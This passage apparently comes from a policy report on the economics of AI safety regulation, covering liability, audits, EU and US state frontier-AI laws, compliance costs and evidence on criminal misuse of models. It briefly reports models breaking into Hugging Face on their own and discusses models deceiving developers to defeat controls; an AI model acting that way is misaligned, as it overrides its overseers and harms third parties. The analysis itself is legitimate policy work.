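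A subsidy for the provider's computing always raises its profits and benefits consumers, because the provider charges less for retraining and the firms' products improve. The firms' own profits fall when computing is expensive, because they process more data and the provider raises its price for each use. The gain to consumers exceeds the public spending only if computing and data preparation are cheap enough and the subsidy isn't too large. These results are about product quality, so they apply to safety only as far as customers notice and value it.

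### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who gets the bill | Who mostly bears it | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Developers | Customers | Installing what is on the list | The list goes out of date |
| Required outcomes | Developers | Customers | Cheaper ways to pass the test | Tests miss rare harms and wrongful refusals |
| Audits | Developers | Owners, especially of small firms | Keeping records and promises | Auditors depend on developers |
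| Identity checks | Developers | Honest users | Being traceable | Criminals use stolen identities or other models |
| Liability | Whoever the court holds responsible | Owners and customers, then victims once the money runs out | Any precaution cheaper than the harm | Some injurers can't pay or nobody can trace them |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers | Customers and owners | Safeguards that lower the premium | Insurers can't price rare disasters |
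| Tax on risky activity | Developers | Customers | Less use, or safer use if the rate varies | Nobody knows the right rate |
| Tax on computing | Buyers of computing | Chip owners in a shortage, customers otherwise | Using less computing, even for safety | It can make a disaster more likely |
| Subsidies | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Whatever qualifies for the money | They pay for work already planned |

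### Duties along the supply chain

Most AI products pass through several companies, so a regulator also has to decide which of them a duty applies to. Ritchie and colleagues report that the UK government's 2022 policy was to regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. That puts most of the burden on the companies that build and sell applications.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how using regulation to shift the cost can go wrong. In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings a general-purpose AI system to some level of safety, and an application company can then make it safer. Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product, while each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue before either invests.

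The table shows an example in which each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, the companies split that revenue equally, and adding x units of safety costs x².

| Minimum safety standard | Added by developer | Added by application company | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the application only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
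| 0.6 for the general model and 1.2 for the application | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The standard of 0.8 makes the product less safe than the companies would have made it without the standard. The developer can stop investing because it knows the law will force the application company to reach 0.8 by itself. The application company pays for the rule, and the developer gains. A standard of 1.1 for the application alone would raise safety, but the developer would leave the application company with no profit.

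A safety standard that applies to both companies raises safety and both companies' profits. Without one, each company pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but gets only half the revenue, so both invest too little. The standard commits each company to an effort that is worthwhile only if the other makes it too.

In Tsoy's model, a standard for the application firms doesn't backfire, and the provider invests at least as much as before. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs and bargaining. The order of events also matters, because Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing and can therefore charge for the safety work it saves its customers. Whether a duty on applications weakens the underlying model may therefore depend on whether contracts can reward the developer for making it safer.

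Tsoy also examines audits that require the provider to do more safety training. Suppose each application firm wants as much protection as 100 of its own training examples would give. The provider's examples are less relevant, so n of them protect a firm only as much as √n of its own. If the provider collects 2,500 examples, they are worth 50, and each firm adds 50 of its own. If an audit makes the provider collect 4,900, they are worth 70, and each firm cuts its own to 30. The product is as safe as before, and the rule has only moved work from the firms to the provider. Safety improves once the provider has to collect more than 10,000.

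Moving the work can still be worthwhile. The provider's 2,400 extra examples save each firm 20 examples. If all examples cost the same, the industry saves money overall with 200 firms, which avoid 4,000 examples in total, but loses money with 50 firms, which avoid 1,000. The provider tends to be the party that can prevent a problem at the lowest cost when many customers share it.

Very strict rules can drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using its model. Suppose access to a model is worth $10 million a year to each of 20 firms, or $200 million in total, and the provider can bargain for half of that. If a new duty costs the provider $120 million a year and saves the firms nothing, the provider will leave, even though the model is worth $80 million more to the industry than the duty costs. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover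 some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. It assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, that similar firms compete, and that no firm uses AI to push the others out. Its main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers. When Tsoy adds that harm, the best level of safety investment doesn't always rise, because a safer product is cheaper to run, so firms sell more of it, which can lead to more accidents.

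Some customers press developers for safety even when the law doesn't require it. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who may not be able to judge a product's safety and may not bear the harm it does to others. A legal duty on developers would therefore make the most difference in the consumer market.

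### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Many compliance costs barely depend on a company's size, because a risk assessment or an outside audit takes similar work whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. These costs therefore take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A small developer can't recover them by raising its price, because larger rivals set the market price and their cost per sale has hardly changed.

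A size threshold exempts developers below some level. The natural place for it is where the rule starts to prevent more harm than it costs. If compliance costs F, each dollar of sales causes h dollars of expected harm, and the rule prevents a share s of that harm, then

threshold revenue = F / (h × s).

If compliance costs $10 million, each dollar of sales causes 4 cents of harm and the rule prevents half of that harm, the threshold is $500 million in sales. This assumes that harm grows with sales, which is plausible for fraud and bad advice. The assumption fails for a dangerous model that a small laboratory sells to a few customers or gives away.

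For that reason, lawmakers sometimes use model size instead of company size. Laufer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses the amount of computing, while a failed California bill, SB 1047, included the money invested. Both are easy to check but only indirectly related to danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed limit lets increasingly dangerous models through. As chips get cheaper, the limit also starts to cover ordinary models that pose little risk.

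A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a developer with $495 million in sales keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Crossing the $500 million line triggers $10 million of compliance costs, so it has to add $50 million in sales just to cover them. It may turn away customers or split in two instead. Duties that grow gradually with size avoid this, though they are harder to write and check.

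Size thresholds also exempt the developers for whom liability works worst, since small companies are the most likely to have too little money to pay damages. Regulators could excuse small developers from paperwork but still require them to carry insurance, with a premium that depends on what their model can do. A government could also pay some of the fixed cost, for example by building and testing a classifier that any developer can use for free. Small developers would then pay only the running cost, which grows with their sales.

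## What do current laws make developers pay?

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had enacted laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. The laws mostly require developers to explain how they manage severe risks, follow the practices they describe and report accidents. None of the American laws sets a minimum amount of monitoring or requires approval before a release, so their direct cost is mainly staff time, fees and audits.

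| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing and fee in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 |
| Training computing above which the strictest duties can apply | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly revenue above which they apply | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
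| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy, though free open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

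The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay mostly helps companies that build or use such systems, so frontier developers gain little unless they sell high-risk systems.

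### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The developer writes its own framework but can be fined for not following it. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

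The law can therefore make voluntary spending compulsory, but only while the promise remains in the developer's framework. A developer that promises to monitor all its agents has to pay for that monitoring, and would have to spend less if it promised less. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature also reduced SB 53's requirements before passing it. One version required yearly audits from 2030, a date that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said was chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left the audits out. Later amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some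 of the incidents that developers must report to those that cause actual harm. California returned to outside checking in 2026 with two laws on AI auditors and verifiers, SB 813 and AB 1405.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version moved oversight from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, in line with California's approach (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). The office can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so the cost of compliance may grow without a new law. PRIA's *New York S 8828*, a bill-tracking service's summary, lists requirements the office may add, including follow-up reports after incidents.

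The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither firm may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules remove the most direct ways to buy a good result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year.

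### Whom the state laws exempt

A developer that has never used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model has no obligations under the three state laws, regardless of what its models can do. A developer that has passed that threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but doesn't need a framework. New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

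The revenue test counts affiliates, so it covers a small laboratory owned by a large company. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a firm whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion does not face the full duties in the year of the jump. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

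Publishing a model's parameters counts as deployment in California and Illinois, so their laws don't exempt open-weight models. But the duties apply to the developer, and people who later download and run the model don't have to supervise it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

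The accord describes an auditor similar to the one Illinois requires, so a company could probably save some money by hiring one firm for both. But Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit, while a signatory that skips the accord's audit breaks only a promise to the president. Illinois accepts compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal one also requires independent audits. The accord probably doesn't qualify because it is voluntary.

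### How much compliance costs

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what these laws cost frontier developers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives figures only for the state. The state Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning the law's proposed public computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million. The bill's sponsors argued that its requirements for developers were minimal compared with what they already did voluntarily. That is plausible for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already published safety frameworks. The law also lets developers meet the reporting requirement with the technical document they usually publish alongside a model.

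The best-known estimate for the EU comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies. It covers high-risk uses of AI, because the original proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The study put the added cost at up to about 17 percent of the investment in a high-risk system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, used the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the think tank treated the burden as an "overhead on all AI spending".

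Renda and two colleagues objected to this use of their figures. The 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems, and only to firms that were not already doing any of the required work. If a tenth of AI spending went on high-risk systems, the overhead across all AI spending would be at most 1.7 percent. Neither figure is much use for estimating a frontier developer's cost, which depends on how many people it needs for testing and paperwork rather than on how much it invests.

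Complying with the three state laws might cost a large developer roughly $14 million, if they require 20 full-time staff at $400,000 each and a $5 million audit. The staffing and audit figures are guesses. The total includes $800,000 for oversight, which New York and Illinois charge to large developers. That assumes each of those two states spends $2 million a year, as California's Department of Justice expected to, and five developers share the bill equally.

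| | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Staff | $8.0 million |
| Audit | $5.0 million |
| Fees to New York and Illinois | $0.8 million |
| Total | $13.8 million |
| Share of sales at Anthropic's 2026 rate | 0.03% |
| Share of sales for a developer with $500 million | 2.8% |

Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of about $44 billion. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would take 0.3 percent of that revenue, about a tenth of the share that a 20 percent monitoring overhead on serving customers would have taken in the first half of the year. The cost could be noticeable for a developer just over the revenue threshold, but the developer might have spent much of that money anyway.

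The state fines are also small. Anthropic's sales averaged about $120 million a day in those nine months, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 12 minutes of sales. A single fine of that size is unlikely to deter a large developer, though the publicity or a series of fines might. The EU can impose far larger fines, since 3% of Anthropic's sales in those nine months alone would be about $1 billion.

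### Does having several laws multiply the cost?

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that all three states use the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. This fits the texts better than the "emerging patchwork" of state laws described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A developer can write one framework, publish one report per model and meet the 72-hour deadline in all three states. Each further state adds only a filing, a fee and some legal advice, unless its law includes a duty that the others lack.

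Illinois adds an audit that the other two states don't require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU creates more duplication. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers report to regulators under EU law, while California requires publication. A developer covered by both laws has to prepare a confidential version and a public one, and check that they agree.

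Congress could remove the costs that state laws impose on developers. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. SB 53 provides that federal law prevails where the two conflict.

### Do safety rules slow developers down?

Industry groups object more to the delay than to the paperwork. Abiri reports that they argue that compliance takes money from research, that reviews lasting months make a model obsolete before its release, and that founders and investors will move to places with fewer rules. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 that development would shift to jurisdictions with little oversight. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, 43 percent of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But founders who consider moving may not do so, and those surveyed complained about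 a shortage of capital as well as regulation.

The best evidence for delay comes from China, which has required security assessments of generative AI since 2023. Abiri reports that Baidu's chatbot Ernie waited about six months for its assessment, but that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once developers knew what documents to supply. Much of the delay from prior approval may therefore be temporary. American developers face no such wait under the state laws, which let them publish their reports on the day they release the model.

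Abiri, who argues that deregulation makes countries less safe, also claims that good rules can speed firms up. IBM reported that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut the time to clear outside data by 58 percent. Firms in a British scheme for testing financial products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40 percent faster than firms seeking ordinary approval. These examples are weak evidence about frontier AI. IBM was describing its own data management, and the British firms were compared with others that also needed a regulator's approval, so the scheme may only have reduced a delay that regulation caused.

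Research on older rules is more useful. Abiri cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on firms' competitiveness. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that EU digital rules impose real costs, especially on small firms, but attributes most of Europe's lag in technology to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and restrictive immigration and labour laws.

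Developers' behaviour suggests that they expect the American laws to slow them little. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, while business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 53. Large firms might also support a law because it serves their interests. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often does so, because the regulated firms have more at stake in the rules than the public does. That explanation is weaker here because the revenue threshold exempts small rivals, which a heavy fixed cost would hurt most, from the expensive duties.

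Even a short delay could cost a large developer more than all the paperwork. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10 percent, or about $12 million a day, a delay of just over one day would lose as much revenue as the $13.8 million compliance bill. The rules would therefore slow developers noticeably only if an audit finding or a promise in a framework held back a release. No public record yet shows that a state law has done this. The costly delays of 2026 came from developers' own decisions and the federal export order.

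### What the laws leave with victims and the public

The state laws don't cover most ordinary misuse. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A gang that directs a model to rob thousands of people falls outside the definition because people are supervising the model, and probably also because the damage is spread over many incidents. The definition also excludes harm from information that was already public.

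Serious misbehaviour can also fall outside the reporting rules. In California and Illinois, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage. Under these laws, OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company to defeat its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

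The laws do not compensate victims. If thieves use a chatbot to steal $10 million from a hospital, the hospital gets none of the fine. In Illinois, fines go into a fund run by the attorney general. New York and Illinois give victims no right to sue under their acts, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, and a developer's published framework may help them show that it broke its own promises. Incident reports would help more, but all three states exempt them from public-records requests.

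California taxpayers pay for enforcement through the state's general budget, while New York and Illinois recover the cost from large developers.

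## How much AI misuse comes from criminals?

The American state laws largely leave out ordinary crime committed with AI, and how much that matters depends on how much misuse comes from criminals. Criminals probably cause most of the financial loss that victims notice and report. The published evidence doesn't show that they account for most misuse, because developers' threat reports describe selected cases and police figures cover only the crimes that victims report.

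### The groups

For comparing safety policies, it is more useful to define criminals as people who misuse AI to make money than as anyone who breaks a law. People seeking money will stop when a scheme is no longer profitable, while a government may continue at a loss. The broader definition would cover nearly all serious misuse, including spying, because a spy who breaks into a foreign ministry's computers breaks that country's law.

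State-backed groups work for a government, as employees or contractors, and want intelligence, influence or control over dissidents. Insiders misuse access their employer gave them, for example to leak a model. Careless or curious users break the rules without intending much harm, for example by asking a chatbot for malware to see whether it will refuse. Other misusers include political activists and companies that try to copy a competitor's model. Google (2026) reported frequent copying attempts by private firms around the world. Harm that models cause on their own, as at Hugging Face, isn't misuse.

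Real cases don't always fit one group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage campaign by Chinese-speaking operators, two of whom were undergraduates. One was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. In another case, a hacker who extorted companies also claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of them for reporting security flaws.

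### Whom developers have caught

The cases OpenAI publishes tend to be political. Of the ten in its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, four probably originated in China and spanned covert influence, hacking and the manipulation of individuals. The other six included a scam from Cambodia and deceptive employment schemes. Of the seven in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, two were scams by profit-seeking criminals and four were covert influence operations. In the seventh, accounts probably based in China gathered information about Americans and drafted emails to US officials.

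However, the cases differ greatly in size, so counting them doesn't measure how much damage each did. One of the February scams, a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. One of the influence operations, run by Chinese law enforcement, involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, influence, surveillance, weapons and attempts to copy Claude. Anthropic says these were the most notable and novel cases it found and "aren't typical misuse," so their mix can't be used to estimate the criminal share. But they show how much damage a few criminals can do. Anthropic suspects that several of the hackers it banned were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it.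 These hackers took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The same report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), state employees and contractors also used Claude for surveillance. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making such work cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

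The largest published sample is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper scores each account from 0 to 100 on the threat posed by the user, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The paper doesn't break the accounts down by motive, so we can't tell from it how many of the users were after money.

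Google has a wider view because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins whichever AI model the attacker used. Google (2025) emphasised state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. That month Google also announced the first case it had found of an attacker using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker was a cybercriminal, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a summary by a member of Google's team. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented that by finding it first.

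European agencies have published more forecasts of AI misuse than counts of it. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime described AI as a way for gangs to automate and expand their work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also in 2025, expected AI to make attacks more frequent and intense over the following two years. Neither agency estimated what share of AI misuse comes from criminals.

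### What victims lose

The best figures on losses come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count AI-related losses (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints with $893 million in losses, or 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of all losses.

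| Crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | 0 | 0 |
| All crimes | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

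Investment scams made up 71 percent of the AI-related losses. Hacking, including data breaches, malware and ransomware, made up less than 1 percent, but its figures are especially incomplete. Ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no amount. Anthropic describes one hacker who wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single victim's data, more than the $1.2 million recorded for all AI-related malware complaints.

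The FBI's total could be too low or too high as a measure of the harm AI causes. It is too low if victims don't know that AI was involved, which the FBI believes is common in investment scams. It is too high to the extent that scammers would have taken the money anyway. IC3 uses the AI label to record a "medium or tool" involved in a crime, which doesn't mean the crime depended on it. The harm that AI adds is

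added loss = total losses × share involving AI × share of those losses that would not have happened without AI.

If a fifth of the losses involving AI would not have happened without it, AI added about $180 million of the reported $893 million. If AI was involved in half of the $17.7 billion that Americans reported losing to online fraud of all kinds, the same assumption gives about $1.8 billion. Nobody has measured how much fraud involves AI, or how much of that would have happened anyway, well enough to choose between these figures. Unreported losses would raise both.

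Developers can't fill the gap from their own records. OpenAI's main evidence about the fake dating service was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. At $5,000 a day, the operation would take in $1.8 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the FBI's AI-related total.

AI also prevents some fraud. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that users send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. OpenAI has claimed that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it causes, because a scammer can send one message to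 thousands of people, while a warning usually protects one person.

### Why the counts mislead

A developer sees only what happens on its own service, and it doesn't look equally hard for every group. Suppose 800 of 1,000 misusers are profit-seeking criminals and 200 work for governments. If the developer catches 5 percent of the criminals and 20 percent of the government users, it catches 40 of each, so criminals make up only half of its recorded cases although they are 80 percent of misusers. Tips from outsiders also affect whom it finds. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

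Police figures have the opposite bias, and would make misuse look mostly criminal even if it were not. Everyone who complains to IC3 is reporting a suspected crime, usually an attempt to take their money. A dissident whom a government tracks with AI may never find out, and a voter who reads a fake comment has no loss to report.

Developers can also count accounts much more easily than they can measure damage. Suppose 824 of 832 banned accounts each caused $10,000 of harm and the other eight each caused $5 million. Those eight would have caused 83 percent of the harm, so the criminals' share of it would depend mostly on who ran those accounts. If spies ran all eight and criminals ran the rest, criminals would make up 99 percent of the accounts but cause only 17 percent of the harm.

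Guru and colleagues found signs that risk is concentrated. Only 54 of the 832 users (6.5 percent) had Claude help them move through a network after breaking in, and these users scored 56.4, above the average of 46.8. The only user known to have scored 100 was behind a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The number of hacking techniques a user tried was a poor guide to risk, so a count of suspicious requests would not have singled out that user.

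Insiders and curious users rarely appear in this evidence. A filter may refuse thousands of curious people a day without anyone investigating them, and there is no reason to mention them in threat reports. If misuse includes every forbidden request, such people could easily outnumber criminals. They add to the cost of supervision but cause little of the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Which models criminals use

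Many criminals use ordinary commercial models. Guru and colleagues found that 80 percent of the banned users in their sample had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the cases Anthropic published in September, users worked with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models.

This could mean that the stronger models' safeguards work, but it is weak evidence. Fable 5 was on public sale for only about two months of the period the report covers, and Mythos was never open to the public. Criminals may also have been satisfied with cheaper models. OpenAI argued in April 2026 that criminal groups will adopt whatever tools are available and "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". OpenAI was arguing against Anthropic's approach of limiting strong security models to a few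 partners, but Anthropic's own cases support the point.

Some criminals use other people's accounts by stealing API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model at the company's expense. One ShinyHunters affiliate attacked other organisations with a victim's key for about three weeks, and a political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The account's owner pays for the computing, so customers who did nothing wrong bear part of the cost of misuse. The activity also looks like the owner's, which makes the misuse harder to attribute. The thefts that Anthropic describes were from its customers, not from its own systems.

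People buy and sell stolen access, and fraudsters also target the buyers. Anthropic found one group selling cheap access to "Claude" that secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Anyone counting accounts can therefore mistake victims for misusers.

Open-weight models are the hardest to study because no developer keeps records of how people use them. The Chinese law enforcement operation that OpenAI described used locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI knew this only because someone involved also used ChatGPT to edit status reports. In October 2025, OpenAI had reported that it was increasingly finding groups that used several models. A group that uses ChatGPT for one task and an open-weight model for the rest appears in OpenAI's records as a minor user, and a group that uses only open-weight models doesn't appear at all.

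### How far open-weight models lag

The lag is the time between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, put it at four to eight months. These estimates predate the strongest models of 2026 and are for general ability, so the current lag on hacking tasks could be quite different.

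By mid-2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 had already caught up with Fable 5 on some security work, finding the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Those tests covered only a few known flaws, so they don't show that Kimi could have matched Fable in a long attack on a well-defended network.

An open-weight model that is as capable as a closed one may still be harder for criminals to use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, far more than any home graphics card has. Most people would have to rent the machines or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can monitor its customers, so an open-weight model is completely unsupervised only when the person misusing it controls the hardware.

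For much fraud, it hardly matters that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. One of the scam networks OpenAI banned in February 2026 posed as law firms that could recover money lost to earlier scams. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from its victims, a task open-weight models could already do well.

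## How does the answer change when most misuse is criminal?

Profit-seeking criminals change the comparison between supervision and restriction in two ways. First, they look for substitutes, so some of the misuse that a developer blocks moves to another model or method. The share that moves is called displacement. Second, they usually can't be made to pay damages, because they work from abroad, hide behind stolen accounts or spend the money before anyone finds them. Developers can't bill them for the monitoring they make necessary, so law-abiding users, developers and the public pay for it.

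### The example with displacement

In the earlier break-even example, a class of use caused $3 billion of expected harm a year. Supervision cost $190 million and blocked half the harm, while restriction cost $1.12 billion and blocked 70 percent. Both figures assumed that blocked misuse never came back. With displacement d,

share of harm prevented = share blocked × (1 − d).

If d is 80 percent, supervision prevents 10 percent of the harm and restriction prevents 14 percent. Doing nothing still costs $3 billion.

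| Displacement | Total for supervision | Total for restriction | Harm above which restriction beats supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.69 billion | $2.02 billion | $4.65 billion |
| 50% | $2.44 billion | $3.07 billion | $9.30 billion |
| 80% | $2.89 billion | $3.70 billion | $23.25 billion |
| 90% | $3.04 billion | $3.91 billion | $46.50 billion |

When 80 percent of misuse is criminal, supervision is still worth having, but it saves only $110 million compared with doing nothing, down from $1.31 billion. Supervision costs 63 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, up from 13 cents. Restriction costs $1.12 billion and prevents $420 million of harm, so it is worse than doing nothing.

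Restriction costs less than doing nothing only if displacement is below about 47 percent, while supervision does so until displacement reaches about 87 percent. If displacement is the same under both policies, supervision is always cheaper than restriction here, because it was already cheaper with no displacement. Restriction could be cheaper if it displaced fewer criminals than supervision did. For example, if supervision displaced 80 percent, restriction would be cheaper if it displaced less than 41 percent. That is possible if a scammer blocked under supervision can open another account with the same developer, while vetting under restriction keeps him out altogether.

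Honest customers also find substitutes, which makes restriction cheaper. If other models replaced 80 percent of the value these customers lose, instead of 60 percent, restriction would cost $3.14 billion in total, still more than doing nothing. The two would cost the same at 85 percent.

The example also assumes that every misuser is a criminal. If criminals caused 60 percent of the harm and no other misusers came back after being blocked, average displacement would be 48 percent, and restriction would cost about as much as doing nothing.

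### Becker's economics of crime

The 80 percent is an assumption, and the economics of crime helps explain what would make it higher or lower. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated an offender as someone who weighs the rewards of crime against the other uses of his time. Leaving out attitudes to risk,

expected gain from crime = Y − c − p × f,

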